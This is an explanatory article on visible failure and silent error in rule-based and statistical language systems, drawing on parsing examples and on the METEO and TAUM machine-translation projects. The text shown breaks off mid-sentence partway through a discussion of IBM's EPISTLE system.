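# Visible failure and silent error in rule-based and statistical language systems

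## What does it mean for a language system to fail visibly or silently?

A language system is a computer program that processes human language. It fails visibly when it signals that it could not handle an input, for example by returning nothing. It makes a silent error when it returns a wrong output with no sign that it is wrong. The difference matters to people who act on the output, because someone who gets no translation will go back to the original text, but someone who gets a wrong one may copy it straight into a letter.

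Until around 1990, most researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computing concerned with human language, wrote rules by hand. After that, more and more of them wrote programs that learn from examples. The two kinds of system tend to differ in whether they fail visibly or silently.

### One sentence, two systems

A parser is a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, such as *The nurse phoned the patient from Leeds*. The structure it returns is called a parse, which linguists usually draw as a tree.

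To build a rule-based parser, a linguist writes a grammar. A few rules are enough for the sentence *The nurse phoned the patient from Leeds*. A sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase. A noun phrase is an article plus a noun, a name, or a smaller noun phrase followed by a prepositional phrase. A verb phrase is a verb plus a noun phrase, or a smaller verb phrase followed by a prepositional phrase. A prepositional phrase is a preposition plus a noun phrase. The parser looks for every way to combine these rules that uses all the words, and it finds two. In one tree, *from Leeds* attaches to *the patient*, so the patient comes from Leeds. In the other, it attaches to *phoned*, so the nurse made the call from Leeds. The grammar allows both trees and contains nothing to rank them.

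A statistical parser starts from a treebank, a collection of sentences that people have annotated with parses. The simplest such parser keeps the same rules and gives each one a probability, which is how often the annotators used it. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 20% of the noun phrases in the treebank and 30% of the verb phrases have a prepositional phrase attached. The probability of a tree is the product of the probabilities of its rules and words. The two trees here differ in only one rule, so the other probabilities cancel, leaving 0.3 against 0.2. The parser returns the more probable tree, in which the nurse phones from Leeds. If these are the only two candidates, that tree has a probability of 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2), or 60%.

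If the writer meant a patient from Leeds, this is a silent error, because nothing in the tree shows that it is wrong. The program computed the 60%, but a parser that prints only its best tree discards it.

Hospital records are more likely to read *Nurse phoned patient from Leeds*. The small grammar has no rule for a common noun without its article, so the rule-based parser finds no complete analysis and returns nothing. A typical statistical parser assigns some probability to patterns missing from its treebank, so it still returns a tree. That tree may be correct, or it may treat *Nurse* as a surname. Moving from newspaper prose to hospital notes is an example of what researchers call domain shift, a difference between the kind of text or speech used to build a system and the kind people then give it.

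### Four outcomes

When a language system receives an input, one of four things happens:

- it returns a right answer;
- it returns a wrong answer with a flag on it, such as a low confidence score or a note that the analysis is only partial;
- it returns a wrong answer with no flag;
- it returns no answer.

A visible failure is a missing answer or a wrong answer that the system flags. A silent error is a wrong answer that it doesn't flag. An answer is right if it matches some outside standard, which in parsing is usually the tree that a human annotator drew. A right answer that the system flags is a false alarm, and it still counts as right here, though checking it takes someone's time.

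Engineers who build reliable computers have long preferred visible failure to silent error. In a 1985 report for Tandem, a maker of fault-tolerant machines, Jim Gray argued that a software module should either work correctly or "detect the fault, signal failure and stop operating". *Background on "fail fast"* (2024) traces the term "fail fast" to that report. A parser that returns nothing is only slightly like Gray's module. Its empty result means that no combination of rules fitted the sentence, but the trees it returns for other sentences may still be wrong.

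Two common measures fail to separate all four outcomes. Coverage is the share of inputs for which a grammar produces at least one parse, right or wrong, so it counts a silent error as a success. Accuracy is the share of inputs that get a right answer, so it counts silent errors and blanks alike as misses and doesn't show how many of a system's failures a user would see.

Brittleness is a sharp loss of a system's performance just outside the conditions its builders had in mind. Its usual opposite is graceful degradation, in which performance falls gradually as inputs get harder or less familiar. Both definitions depend on what "performance" means, and that meaning has changed as the phrase "graceful degradation" moved from field to field.

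### Where "graceful degradation" comes from

The phrase "graceful degradation" comes from fault-tolerant computing, which took shape in the 1960s around machines that keep working when parts of them break. In *A Multiprocessing Structure*, Alonso, Hopkins and Thaler (1967) sketched a computer for spacecraft on planetary missions. It would have to run for several years with perhaps millions of electronic elements, some of which would certainly fail. The established remedy was redundancy, in which spare elements mask failures and keep the machine running at full strength until there are more failures than spares and the whole system goes down. Alonso and colleagues described graceful degradation as a "new concept", a way of organising the machine so that a failure lowers its throughput without stopping it.

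Their design had a group of processors with no master, which shared one data line and a common memory. A processor that takes on a job broadcasts this on the line, and every other processor stores the message. If a processor breaks down, it must send a failure message. The others then reopen its unfinished jobs, and another processor redoes the work from the data in common memory. When the system is overloaded, urgent jobs go first and the rest wait.

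As this machine degrades, it gets through less work, but its results stay correct because the design assumes that each processor detects its own fault before its current job ends and before it issues a false result. Alonso and colleagues wrote that the value of the recovery procedure depended heavily on error detection, which they expected to be one of the harder parts of the design. Graceful degradation, in the setting where it was first used, therefore required visible failure, since an undetected fault in a processor would have defeated the scheme.

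David Marr, who worked on vision at MIT, gave the phrase "graceful degradation" a different meaning in 1976. His *Early Processing of Visual Information* set out four principles for designing complex symbolic systems. One of them, graceful degradation, is that poorer data should still yield at least part of the answer wherever possible. If a program can get only a rough two-dimensional description from a drawing, it should still be able to compute a rough three-dimensional description of the thing drawn. Here the input gets worse without any component breaking, and the answer loses detail but can still be true. This meaning drops the requirement that a part's failure be visible.

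Neural network researchers valued the same property in the 1980s, and one of their small demonstrations shows how it can lead to silent error. The network stored facts about the members of two fictional gangs. When one member's occupation was missing, the network filled in the occupation of the members most like that person. Its designers thought this was a sensible way to guess but acknowledged that the guess could be wrong, and someone reading the output sees an occupation whether it is right or not.

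In work on language, "graceful degradation" usually describes average accuracy, which can fall gradually from 90% to 80% to 70% even though the system gets each sentence either right or wrong. Many wrong parse trees are mostly right, but that is little help to a user who needs a particular fact, such as whether a patient lives in Leeds. If the system flags none of its wrong answers, graceful degradation means a growing number of silent errors.

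### An invented test

Suppose a hand-written grammar and a statistical parser each process 100 sentences of a familiar kind and then 100 of an unfamiliar kind, and neither flags any of them. These figures are made up to show how the measures differ and are not evidence about real systems.

| System and sentences | Right | Wrong, flagged | Wrong, not flagged | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, familiar | 82 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
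| Grammar, unfamiliar | 45 | 0 | 10 | 45 |
| Statistical parser, familiar | 90 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Statistical parser, unfamiliar | 76 | 0 | 24 | 0 |

The grammar is brittle in accuracy, which drops 37 points on unfamiliar sentences, compared with 14 for the statistical parser. The statistical parser does worse on silent errors, which rise from 10 to 24, compared with a rise from 6 to 10 for the grammar. On the unfamiliar sentences, a person who believed every tree would be misled by 24 of the statistical parser's 100 trees (24%) and 10 of the grammar's 55 (18%). The gap between these rates is much smaller than the gap between the error counts because the grammar returned far fewer trees.

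Anyone running the grammar would also see the blanks rise from 12 to 45 and conclude that the text had changed. The statistical parser returns 100 trees for each batch, and without an answer key the second hundred look much like the first.

This does not make the grammar the better system. On the unfamiliar sentences, the statistical parser gives 31 more right answers but also makes 14 more silent errors, and many users would accept that trade-off. Adding a confidence score that flagged half of the parser's 24 errors would turn 12 of them into visible failures without changing its accuracy.

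### From rules to statistics

The statistical approach was partly a revival. Church and Mercer (1993), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Computational Linguistics Using Large Corpora*, dated its first peak to the 1950s and gave several reasons for its return, the most immediate being the growth in data. Ten years earlier a collection of one million words had seemed large, but by 1993 many sites held hundreds of millions. Funders and researchers had also come to want numerical evaluation. Speech researchers had already debated the two approaches, because the knowledge-based systems of the early 1970s had disappointed. An IBM recogniser with scores hand-tuned by experts got 35% of its test sentences right, and the same design trained on recorded speech got 82–83%. The IBM group then removed the pronunciation dictionary and had the system treat each word's spelling as its pronunciation,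 so that *through* became something like "tuh huh ruh oh uu guh huh". After training, this version still got 43% right, more than the hand-tuned original.

The complaint that rule-based systems were brittle was part of the same argument. A grammar could do well in the narrow domain it was written for but fail on ordinary text. Church and Mercer contrasted "broad (though possibly superficial) coverage of unrestricted text" with deep analysis of artificially restricted domains. Their main example was the part-of-speech tagger, a program that labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Most of the taggers they listed, many of them statistical, labelled at least 95% of words correctly on practically any text. (At 95%, a twenty-word sentence contains one wrong label on average, and it looks no different from the correct ones.) By the end of the decade the statistical approach had a textbook,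 Manning and Schütze's *Foundations of Statistical Natural Language Processing* (1999), and *Statistical Methods* (Abney, 2002) called the approach standard practice. Its supporters praised it as "robust", which commonly meant, among other things, that a system always produces some output, however badly formed the input, even if that output is always wrong.

Robustness in this sense eliminates the blank outputs that showed users a rule-based system had failed. Did the move from rules to statistics cure brittleness, or did it replace one kind with another that is harder to see? How did it affect people's ability to catch a system's failures and their trust in its answers?

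## What did a rule-based system do with a sentence its rules did not cover?

A strict rule-based parser returns an analysis only if its rules account for every word of a sentence. If they fail to cover even one word, it returns nothing, no matter how much of the sentence it has already analysed. The small grammar that found two trees for *The nurse phoned the patient from Leeds* can show how this happens. Suppose it is paired with a dictionary that lists *the* as an article, *nurse*, *doctor*, *patient* and *ward* as nouns, *phoned* as a verb, *in* as a preposition and *and* as a conjunction.

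### One parse and two failures

The parser accepts *The nurse phoned the doctor*. It looks up each word and gets article, noun, verb, article, noun. It joins *the* and *nurse* into a noun phrase and does the same for *the doctor*. It then joins *phoned* and *the doctor* into a verb phrase, and joins *the nurse* to that verb phrase to form a sentence. Because this sentence spans all five words, the parser returns the tree.

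A strict parser can't parse *The nurse phoned the registrar* if its dictionary has no entry for *registrar*. Its rules apply to categories such as "noun", and *registrar* has no category. The parser still builds the noun phrase *the nurse*, but it can't build the second noun phrase it needs to form a verb phrase with *phoned*, so it stops with one noun phrase and three unattached words. Any English speaker can see from the word's position that *registrar* is almost certainly a noun. The noun-phrase rule would support that guess, but a strict parser doesn't use its rules to infer the category of an unknown word.

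Suppose a parser's dictionary contains every word in *The nurse phoned the doctor and the patient*, but its grammar has no rule for conjunctions. The parser builds three noun phrases, then the verb phrase *phoned the doctor*, then a complete sentence from the first five words. Because it cannot build a sentence that spans all eight words, it discards everything it has built and returns nothing.

We can fix this by adding a rule that two noun phrases joined by a conjunction form a noun phrase. The rule does not cover sentences that join two verbs or two clauses, and it makes some phrases ambiguous. *The doctor and the patient in the ward*, for example, now has two analyses, one with both people in the ward and one with only the patient there.

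Large grammars failed in the same way. *Learning Unification-Based Natural Language Grammars* (Osborne, 1994) includes a trace from a parsing program that came with one of the largest grammars of English then available. Given the phrase *all abbeys and an abbot*, the program ran for half a minute, generated 381 pieces of analysis and printed "No parses". It could parse *all abbeys and all abbots* and *an abbey and an abbot*, so it had the words and some rule for *and*. The printout showed that the parse had failed but not why, and a user would have needed a grammarian to find the cause.

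### Why the gaps never closed

The obvious response to a gap in the rules is to write another rule, but in 1987 the linguist Geoffrey Sampson argued that this work would never end. Taylor, Grover and Briscoe described his evidence before challenging it in their 1989 reply, *The Syntactic Regularity of English Noun Phrases*. Sampson had sorted 8,328 noun phrases from a treebank of ordinary published English by their sequence of parts, such as an article followed by a noun, and found 747 patterns. The most common occurred 1,135 times, and 468 occurred only once.

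A linguist might have hoped for a clean break in such a list, with regular constructions on one side and a few freaks on the other. Sampson found none. As the patterns get rarer there are more of them, so together they still make up a noticeable share of the text. Suppose "rare" means turning up no more than once for every thousand appearances of the commonest pattern. By Sampson's figures, about one noun phrase in 16 then belongs to some rare pattern or other. This is what people mean by a long tail. If each pattern needs its own rule, most rules describe a single phrase, and the next batch of text will call for more of them. Sampson concluded that "the enterprise of formulating watertight generative grammars appears doomed to failure". (A generative grammar is a finite set of rules that defines which sentences belong to a language.)

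Taylor and colleagues replied that the tail came largely from how Sampson had counted. His treebank used flat trees, in which *the car*, *the old car* and *the big old car* are three different patterns, and each further adjective makes another. A grammar can cover the whole series with four rules if one of them adds an adjective to a noun group and can apply again to its own output. One of the patterns that occurred only once was that of *the old tension-bar-sprung Morris Minor*, which is grammatically ordinary.

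They then tested a real grammar, from the British Alvey research project, on 10,014 noun phrases from the same treebank. With 54 rules, it gave the right analysis for 9,702 of them, or 96.88%. This figure is somewhat generous, because they added eight of the rules during the experiment and checked only one example of each pattern, assuming the rest would behave alike. They ended up applying the rules by hand, because the automatic parser returned so many analyses per phrase that picking out the right one took longer.

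The reply is stronger on the narrow question, since 54 rules are plainly better than 747. But covering 96.88% of noun phrases is a much weaker result than covering 96.88% of sentences, because a strict parser returns no analysis of a sentence if it fails on even one noun phrase. The sample had 10,150 noun phrases in 38,212 words, or about five in a twenty-word sentence. If each has an independent 3.12% chance of defeating the grammar, about 15% of such sentences contain at least one that does, even without counting failures on verbs or clauses.

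Of the 312 phrases that the grammar missed, 122 lacked a head noun, as in *those who perpetuate it*. Fixing that alone would have raised coverage to about 98.1%. The other 190 were scattered over 74 patterns, including dates, measurements such as *the 5 shilling shares*, and a description of some little capsules that the speaker interrupted to hold up a teaspoon. Taylor and colleagues regarded most of these as oversights that a grammarian could fix, and they were probably right, but each fix after the first would have raised coverage very little. They conceded that there is good reason to think "all grammars leak" slightly.

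Five years later, Osborne judged that the reply had weakened Sampson's argument without refuting it, since the grammar still left phrases unparsed. Whether or not a complete grammar was possible in principle, he knew of no hand-built grammar with wide coverage that had closed its gaps. The big English grammars of the time each had roughly a thousand rules and had taken years of skilled work, and the language kept changing.

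### METEO and its translators

A builder who can't write rules for every sentence can choose a kind of text in which the rules cover most sentences, and pay someone to deal with the rest. The Canadian government did this with weather forecasts, which it had to publish in both English and French. A translator in its weather unit suggested the idea, thinking the forecasts were repetitive enough for a machine. In May 1975 the government gave the job to TAUM, the machine translation group at the University of Montreal. *The METEO System* (Thouin, 1982) reports that the system, METEO, went into service in May 1977 and covered the whole country a year later.

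Kittredge's *The Development of Automated Translation Systems in Canada* describes the routine before METEO. A translator watched a teletype, picked out the English bulletins from the other weather data, typed a French version of each and handed it to an operator. The French version had to go back within 30 minutes. The work was so repetitive that translators got bored and made many mistakes, and few stayed longer than six months.

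Weather forecasts are repetitive, which bored translators but suited a hand-written grammar. A typical forecast sentence is *Rain today ending late this afternoon*, which has no tensed verb and would fail in a grammar of normal English. Nearly all forecast sentences belong to one of five types, grouped by subject, such as wind or temperature. The most complex type can have a weather condition, a change in that condition, a place and a time, usually in that order, but only the condition is required. Chandioux (1976), in *METEO, an operational system for the translation of public weather forecasts*, reported that the main dictionary had about 1,200 entries.

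METEO rejected any sentence with a word missing from its dictionary or a construction its grammar did not cover. It also rejected ambiguous sentences, because its parser accepted a sentence only when it could build exactly one analysis. *The nurse phoned the patient from Leeds* has two parse trees, so it would have gone to a human translator. METEO did not give the translator a partial translation of a rejected sentence or a list of candidates. There was at least one exception to these rules. Canada has too many place names to list, so the 1976 parser could treat an unknown word as a place name if the context fitted.

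The office's routine depended on these rejections. Every few minutes, the weather service's mainframe paused its atmospheric simulation and ran METEO on any bulletins that had arrived. Rejected sentences appeared in English on a translator's screen. The translator typed the French, the program inserted it into the bulletin, and the network carried the finished text to radio stations and newspapers. Translators did not have to revise the sentences METEO accepted, and Kittredge mentions only occasional spot checks.

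In Thouin's figures, the unit had 18,000 words to translate each day and submitted about 11,000 of them to METEO. The rest belonged to kinds of text, such as ice warnings and general synopses, that METEO was not designed to handle. METEO translated about 80% of what it received without human help, which was some 8,800 words, or about half the unit's daily total. The sentences it rejected contained the other 2,200 or so. A professional translator normally translates about 2,000 words a day, according to *"Specialized" Machine Translation* (Chandioux and Grimaila, 1996), so METEO's visible failures left the unit with roughly one person's daily work.

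Rejected sentences also meant that the unit could never leave the machine to run unattended. The sample bulletin that Kittredge prints has five sentences. If METEO rejects one sentence in five at random, only about a third of such bulletins get through untouched, and the others wait for someone at the terminal. The government gained a French service for the whole of Canada with no extra staff, at a cost that Chandioux estimated in 1976 to be about a third that of human translation. It also kept its translators. By 1982 all but one of them had been in the unit for at least two or three years, and Thouin thought one reason might be that the machine now left them the harder sentences. For the system's first three years, the translators also read printouts of its translations and asked for changes.

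Kittredge ranked bad punctuation, spacing or formatting as the most common cause of rejection, followed by words missing from the dictionary. Unusual constructions were the rarest cause, and most rejections had little to do with the richness of English. A rejection often meant that someone in a regional office had mistyped a bulletin or ignored the house style. A system that translated everything would have had to guess what the typist meant.

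The constructions METEO's grammar did not cover were rare, but they included the kind of sentence in which a mistranslation could do most harm. Forecasters dropped their telegraphic style when conditions were dangerous. One bulletin from Winnipeg contained a sentence beginning "Persons in or near this area should be on the lookout", followed by advice about severe weather. The tensed verb put the sentence outside METEO's grammar, so METEO passed it to a human. This happened because unusual wording and unusual weather tend to occur together in forecasts, not because anyone had designed METEO to recognise danger.

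TAUM could have extended the grammar to cover many such sentences, but Kittredge thought the program would have grown enormously and still produced French that nobody could vouch for. Less than 1% of a typical text fell outside the standard style, so it was cheaper to leave that part to a translator. Thouin agreed that the grammar had reached "some kind of ceiling" and that covering rarer cases was no longer worthwhile.

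This arrangement was practical because the subject was so narrow. The dictionary was small, there was enough text to justify building it, and a rejected sentence was short and made sense by itself, so a translator could deal with it quickly. Even forecasts slightly different from the Canadian ones contained language the rules did not cover. When John Chandioux, who had led the METEO team, adapted the system for American forecasts at the 1996 Atlanta Olympics, the style was too different for him to simply reuse the grammar and dictionary. His firm issued nine versions of the new ones, starting a few hours before the opening ceremony. Meanwhile, one meteorologist began misspelling *tomorrow* as *tommorrow*, and *Georgia Horse Park* was shortened to *GHP* within days.

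METEO could still mistranslate a sentence it accepted. Thouin wanted translators to be able to reread its output, and by 1996 they were doing so. The system stayed in use until 2001, when a rival supplier won the contract. The government department told the Canadian International Trade Tribunal (2002) that the two bids had differed essentially on price and that the quality of METEO's translations was not at issue.

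### TAUM-AVIATION

In 1976, before METEO was fully installed, TAUM began work on translating aircraft maintenance manuals. Kittredge cites one aeroplane whose English documentation ran to 90 million words. The four qualified translators would have needed well over ten years to translate it into French, and by then the aeroplane would have been obsolete.

The manuals were far harder to parse than forecasts. They stacked nouns, as in *wing fold logic tree diagram*, so a parser had to work out which noun modified which. They also contained instructions such as *Remove dust cap and drain plug*, where *drain* could be a noun or a second verb. TAUM-AVIATION's dictionary had notes on the kinds of object each verb accepts. Since one can't drain a plug, the parser rejected the reading with two verbs. Someone had to write such notes for every word, and Kittredge estimated that a thousand entries in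 a field like this could take a linguist several months.

TAUM's designers chose not to depend on "fail-soft" strategies, in which a parser that finds no complete analysis relaxes some of its rules or passes on whatever fragments it has. Isabelle and Bourbeau explain in *TAUM-AVIATION* that these strategies make the quality of the output "totally unpredictable". All of the output would go to a human reviser, and the designers didn't want to bury that person in "linguistic garbage". As a result, the system produced nothing for between 20% and 40% of sentences as of 1981.

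TAUM-AVIATION translated the hydraulics manuals of the CP-140, a patrol aircraft that Canada had on order, in a successful public demonstration in March 1979 (Macklovitch, 1984). It was already clear by then that the other manuals would not be ready before the planes arrived in 1980. The federal Treasury Board approved a new contract on condition that the system be independently evaluated, and the evaluation took place in March 1980.

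The evaluator found that somewhat more than half of the text units (sentences, titles and labels) got through the system, in French that was generally acceptable if heavy, and rated its quality at 80% of a human first draft. The costs, in Canadian cents per word, came out like this:

| Task | TAUM-AVIATION | Human translation |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the text | 1.4 | none |
| Drafting the translation | 7.9 | 10.0 |
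| Human revision | 6.8 | 3.0 |
| Transcription and proofreading | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Total | 18.3 | 14.5 |

AVIATION produced drafts more cheaply than a human translator, but the cost of revision cancelled the saving. Correcting its drafts took at least twice as long as correcting a human's, and Kittredge points out that revisers earned much more than the translators they usually revised. He attributes some of the extra time to the awkwardness of working from raw printouts. METEO's rejections had at least kept its output good enough for the government to publish unrevised. AVIATION rejected a larger share of its input, and the rest of its output still contained mistakes that a reviser had to correct.

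Isabelle and Bourbeau thought the direct cost could come down to an acceptable level, partly by reducing the share of sentences with no translation. Scale was the larger obstacle, because the system would have had to translate at least six million words a year to pay for itself. That meant going beyond hydraulics, and every new field needed its own dictionary work. The evaluator concluded that nobody could say the system would be cheaper overall than human translation. The government stopped the funding, and TAUM broke up.

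The developers reasonably objected that the system had processed only about 100,000 words in total, and that one cost study was little guide to how it might have improved. In the final year they ran two tests of their own, one on hydraulics and one on electronics. In both, more than 70% of the faults had a known remedy, and they estimated that twelve person-months would correct the vast majority of those. The grammar carried over to electronics but the dictionary didn't, and the notes on which objects each verb accepts, written for hydraulics, now did more harm than good. Like the reply to Sampson, this is an argument that each gap could be fixed, and it is probably right. But it gave sponsors no date by which few enough gaps would remain, which Kittredge saw as the reason planners lose interest in such systems.

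A system that rejects input it can't fully analyse has what Boitet (1988), in *Bernard Vauquois' contribution to the theory and practice of building MT systems*, calls the "all-or-nothing" problem, which gets worse as the unit of translation grows. A system that works on several paragraphs at once, to work out what a pronoun refers to, will almost always meet something it can't analyse, and most of the text then goes untranslated. Tuning a large grammar of Russian had also convinced Bernard Vauquois's machine translation group at Grenoble that new constructions would keep turning up. In the early 1970s Vauquois decided that the group's systems should translate any input and a human should revise the result. Boitet remarks that the earlier practice of rejecting sentences had been comfortable "for MT builders, not for users". Boitet (1987), in *Current machine translation systems developed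 with GETA's methodology and software tools*, calls systems that translate any input "total" and those that reject some sentences "partial", and counts METEO as partial only until August 1985.

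## How reliable a warning was a missing parse?

When Vauquois's group decided to translate every sentence, it gave up a signal that METEO's translators had worked from, the missing parse. How much it lost depends on how reliable that signal was. A grammar could fail to give a warning when something was wrong, or give one when nothing was. Measuring both kinds of error requires running a grammar on text that its developers did not choose and checking the results by hand.

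### A grammar away from home

The English Resource Grammar is a precision grammar, meant to accept only well-formed sentences and give them correct structures. Linguists at Stanford began writing it in 1993, mainly for conversations about scheduling meetings and emails about online shopping. *Road-testing the English Resource Grammar over the British National Corpus* (Baldwin, Bender and colleagues, 2004) describes a test of the grammar on 20,000 strings chosen at random from a large collection of written British English. Many of the strings were headings or other fragments, not sentences.

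The grammar's dictionary had about 10,500 entries. Apart from names and numbers, a single word missing from it was enough to make a parse fail, and only 32% of the strings were free of such words. The grammar found at least one parse for 57% of that 32%. When the team inspected the parses, they found a correct one for 83% of the strings that had any. Per 1,000 strings, this comes to:

| Outcome | Strings per 1,000 |
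|---|---|
| No parse, at least one word missing from the dictionary | 680 |
| No parse, all words in the dictionary | 138 |
| Parsed, with a correct analysis among the results | 151 |
| Parsed, with no correct analysis among the results | 31 |

If we treat a missing parse as a warning that the grammar has no correct analysis of a string, the warning appeared for 818 of the 849 strings that had none, or 96%. But most of those 818 contained a word missing from the dictionary, which a dictionary lookup could have detected without a grammar. Among the 320 strings whose words were all listed, 169 had no correct analysis, and the warning appeared for 138 of them, or 82%.

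Someone using the parses would care more about the strings that did get a parse. There were 182 of these, and 31 (17%) received no correct analysis. These 31 were silent errors, and they came from a rule-based system built for precision.

A gap in the rules can produce a wrong parse instead of no parse. If the small grammar that found two trees for *The nurse phoned the patient from Leeds* lacked the rule that attaches a prepositional phrase to a noun phrase, the parser would still accept the sentence, but it would return only the tree in which the call came from Leeds. If the writer meant a patient from Leeds, that tree would be wrong, and nothing in the output would show it. The sentence would even look safer, because the parser would no longer find it ambiguous. METEO rejected any sentence with more than one analysis, so it would have accepted this one because of the missing rule.

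The 151 strings in the third row were not all successes either. For strings of 10 to 20 words, the grammar returned 64 analyses on average, and its rules did not rank them. If exactly one of the 64 is right, a random choice finds it less than 2% of the time. A practical system therefore needs a way to choose, and Baldwin and colleagues planned to use statistics. Each wrong choice adds a silent error. If the system chose correctly for 80% of the 151 strings (an invented figure), the user would get 121 correct trees and 61 wrong ones, a third of the output.

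The grammar usually parsed more than 80% of sentences in new text of the kinds it was written for, and at least 90% of those parsed sentences had a correct analysis. On unfamiliar text, the share of strings with no parse rose from under 20% to 43%, even with unlisted words excluded, and the share of parsed strings with no correct analysis rose from at most 10% to 17%. Missing parses therefore gave more warnings as the grammar became less reliable, but errors also became more common in the strings that did parse, where there was no warning.

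### What set off the alarm

To find out why strings had failed, Baldwin and colleagues rewrote them bit by bit until the grammar accepted them. They considered only strings whose words were all in the dictionary.

| Cause of failure | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing dictionary entry | 40% | *attack* listed as a verb but not as a noun |
| Missing construction | 39% | *He's a hell of a nice guy* |
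| Garbage string | 11% | an address, or an ungrammatical sentence |
| Error in preparing the text | 4% | *Whilst* mistaken for a name |
| Sentence fragment | 4% | *Small world* |
| Parser reached its resource limit | 4% | a sentence with many possible attachments |

(The published shares add up to 102%.)

When a precision grammar failed to parse a sentence, the fault was usually in the grammar rather than the sentence, even though such a grammar is supposed to reject bad English. Only 11% of the diagnosed causes were garbage in the input. *Beauty and the Beast*, a later account by Baldwin, Beavers and colleagues, lowers this to 8%, of which 6% were ungrammatical strings and 2% were oddities of layout, such as the *(a)* that opens an item in a list, which the parser took for the article *a*. These are shares of causes, and one string could have several dictionary gaps, so the share of failed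 strings that were garbage must have been somewhat higher, though still a minority.

A parse can also be missing because the parser ran out of resources. The parser can store only so many partial analyses, and a long sentence with many attachments can reach that limit before the parser completes a tree. The rules may cover such a sentence, and a machine with more memory might parse it. The user sees the same missing parse that a misspelling would cause.

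A single missing parse can also hide several faults. One of the failed sentences begins *Always exercise gently to begin with, building up gradually over a period of time*, and goes on to say that there is never any need to strain yourself. Baldwin and colleagues traced the failure to four missing dictionary entries: *exercise* as a verb without an object, *to begin with* as a fixed phrase, *build up* without an object, and *never* in the position it had here. If a grammarian had repaired only three of them, the parser would still have returned nothing. An undergraduate who was new to the grammar learned to diagnose about 100 examples a day this way, which is fast enough to be useful for developing a grammar but doesn't help someone waiting for a translation.

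How often a parse was missing depended on how strict the grammar was. In *Apportioning Development Effort in a Probabilistic LR Parsing System Through Evaluation* (1996), Carroll and Briscoe took 250 sentences that their grammar could parse. The grammar let any verb appear in any pattern, for instance with or without an object. When they restricted each verb to the patterns that a large dictionary listed for it, 31 of the sentences (12%) no longer got a parse, because the dictionary had left out patterns that real writers use. Stricter entries can rule out wrong parses, but here they also rejected perfectly usable sentences.

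### Fewer blanks in later versions

Members of DELPH-IN, an international group of researchers who build precision grammars, kept expanding the English Resource Grammar. The release notes for the *English Resource Grammar* give the 2023 version's coverage as 93.77% on 100,000 items. This figure is not comparable with the 2004 test result, because the items come from a treebank that the developers update alongside the grammar, so they had already worked on the text for years.

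Coverage doesn't count correct parses. *Measuring Implemented Grammar Evolution* (Flickinger, 2018), by the grammar's main author, lists for eight collections of text how many sentences the 2014 version parsed and for how many an annotator confirmed a correct analysis. Of 11,558 sentences from Wikipedia, 909 got no parse and another 1,412 got parses but no confirmed analysis. A missing parse therefore gave warning for only 39% of the sentences without a confirmed analysis. In seven of the eight collections, more sentences got parses but no confirmed analysis than got no parse at all.

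These figures slightly understate how well the grammar did. The annotation tool showed only the 500 top-ranked parses of each sentence, so some of the unconfirmed sentences had a correct parse further down the list. With a newer tool and the 2018 grammar, the confirmed share for Wikipedia rose from 80% to 89%. Still, one would expect this pattern, because filling gaps in a grammar reduces missing parses faster than wrong ones, so missing parses become a smaller share of the failures.

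Some of the new rules also made the grammar accept more bad English. The 2014 version did not generally allow a plural noun as the first part of a compound. It could parse a phrase like *weapons production* only if its dictionary had a special entry for *weapons*, and it had such entries only for common cases. The 2018 version has rules that allow such compounds, and 1,055 confirmed analyses use them. It also accepts *flowers garden*, which the older version correctly rejected.

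### Error mining

One blank gives little clue to its cause, but a grammarian with a quarter of a million of them can look for what they have in common. In 2004 van Noord, in *Error Mining for Wide-Coverage Grammar Engineering*, reported doing this with Alpino, a parser with a hand-written grammar of Dutch. In the autumn of 2002 van Noord had run it on 2.9 million newspaper sentences of up to 20 words, which would have kept one PC busy for about 100 days. Alpino found a complete parse for 91.4% of them. Each word *w* then got a score, its "parsability":

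R(w) = C(w | OK) / C(w)

Here C(w) is the number of sentences that contain the word, and C(w | OK) is the number of those that got a complete parse. A word that causes no trouble should score about the same as the parser's overall coverage, 0.914. The word *begunstigden* appeared in 11 sentences, none of which got a complete parse, so its score was 0/11. If failures were random, the chance of all 11 failing would be about two in a trillion. The dictionary listed *begunstigden* only as a verb form meaning "favoured", but it is also a noun meaning "beneficiaries".

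The same formula works for sequences of words. The preposition *via* scored above 0.9, but Alpino could not parse sentences with *via via*, a Dutch expression for a roundabout route. To keep the list short, van Noord included a longer sequence only if it scored lower than every shorter sequence inside it, and ignored anything found in fewer than five failed sentences.

The resulting list separated causes that a missing parse alone does not distinguish. It contained misspellings, chess diagrams and phrases in English, French and German, none of which were the grammar's fault. It also contained 469 "sentences" that began with a comma and the Dutch for *asks*, because the program that split the text into sentences had been cutting quotations off from the words that reported them. Most of the problems, though, were incomplete dictionary entries like the one for *begunstigden*. Van Noord corrected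 many of the faults, and by January 2004 coverage had risen to about 95%, including on newspapers that were not used in the first run. The parser's accuracy on a separate treebank also rose over the following months, though other improvements to the system contributed. De Kok and van Noord, in *A generalized method for iterative error mining in parsing results*, describe a later refinement that divides the blame for a failed sentence among its words in proportion to how suspicious each one is.

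This was probably the best use anyone made of the missing parse. It needed no annotated text, and it turned failures that annoyed users into a list of problems for grammarians to fix. But it could find only faults that caused parses to fail. Van Noord pointed out that a gap often rules out the intended parse but still allows wrong ones, as in the Leeds example, and that the method does not detect this. He tried to solve the problem by also counting a parse as a failure if Alpino's statistical model gave it a low score. The new list mostly identified sentences with words left out, because the model heavily penalised the rules for such sentences whether or not the parse was right. Someone still had to check the trees to find the silent errors.

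### Parsers that always return something

When no parse covered the whole sentence, Alpino returned as few partial parses as it could, so its users did not normally see an empty result. Van Noord counted these cases as failures for error mining. Other developers had been building systems that returned output without a full parse since the early 1980s.

*The Fitted Parse* (Jensen and Heidorn, 1983) describes how EPISTLE, an IBM system for checking the grammar and style of business letters, handled sentences that its rules could not parse. A checker that returns nothing for odd sentences is not much use, because those are the ones that need checking. In December 1981, EPISTLE's roughly 250 rules had failed on 832 of 2,254 sentences from real letters. Jensen and Heidorn thought a grammar covering all and only the sentences of English was an impractical goal, so they added a second procedure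 for sentences without a parse.

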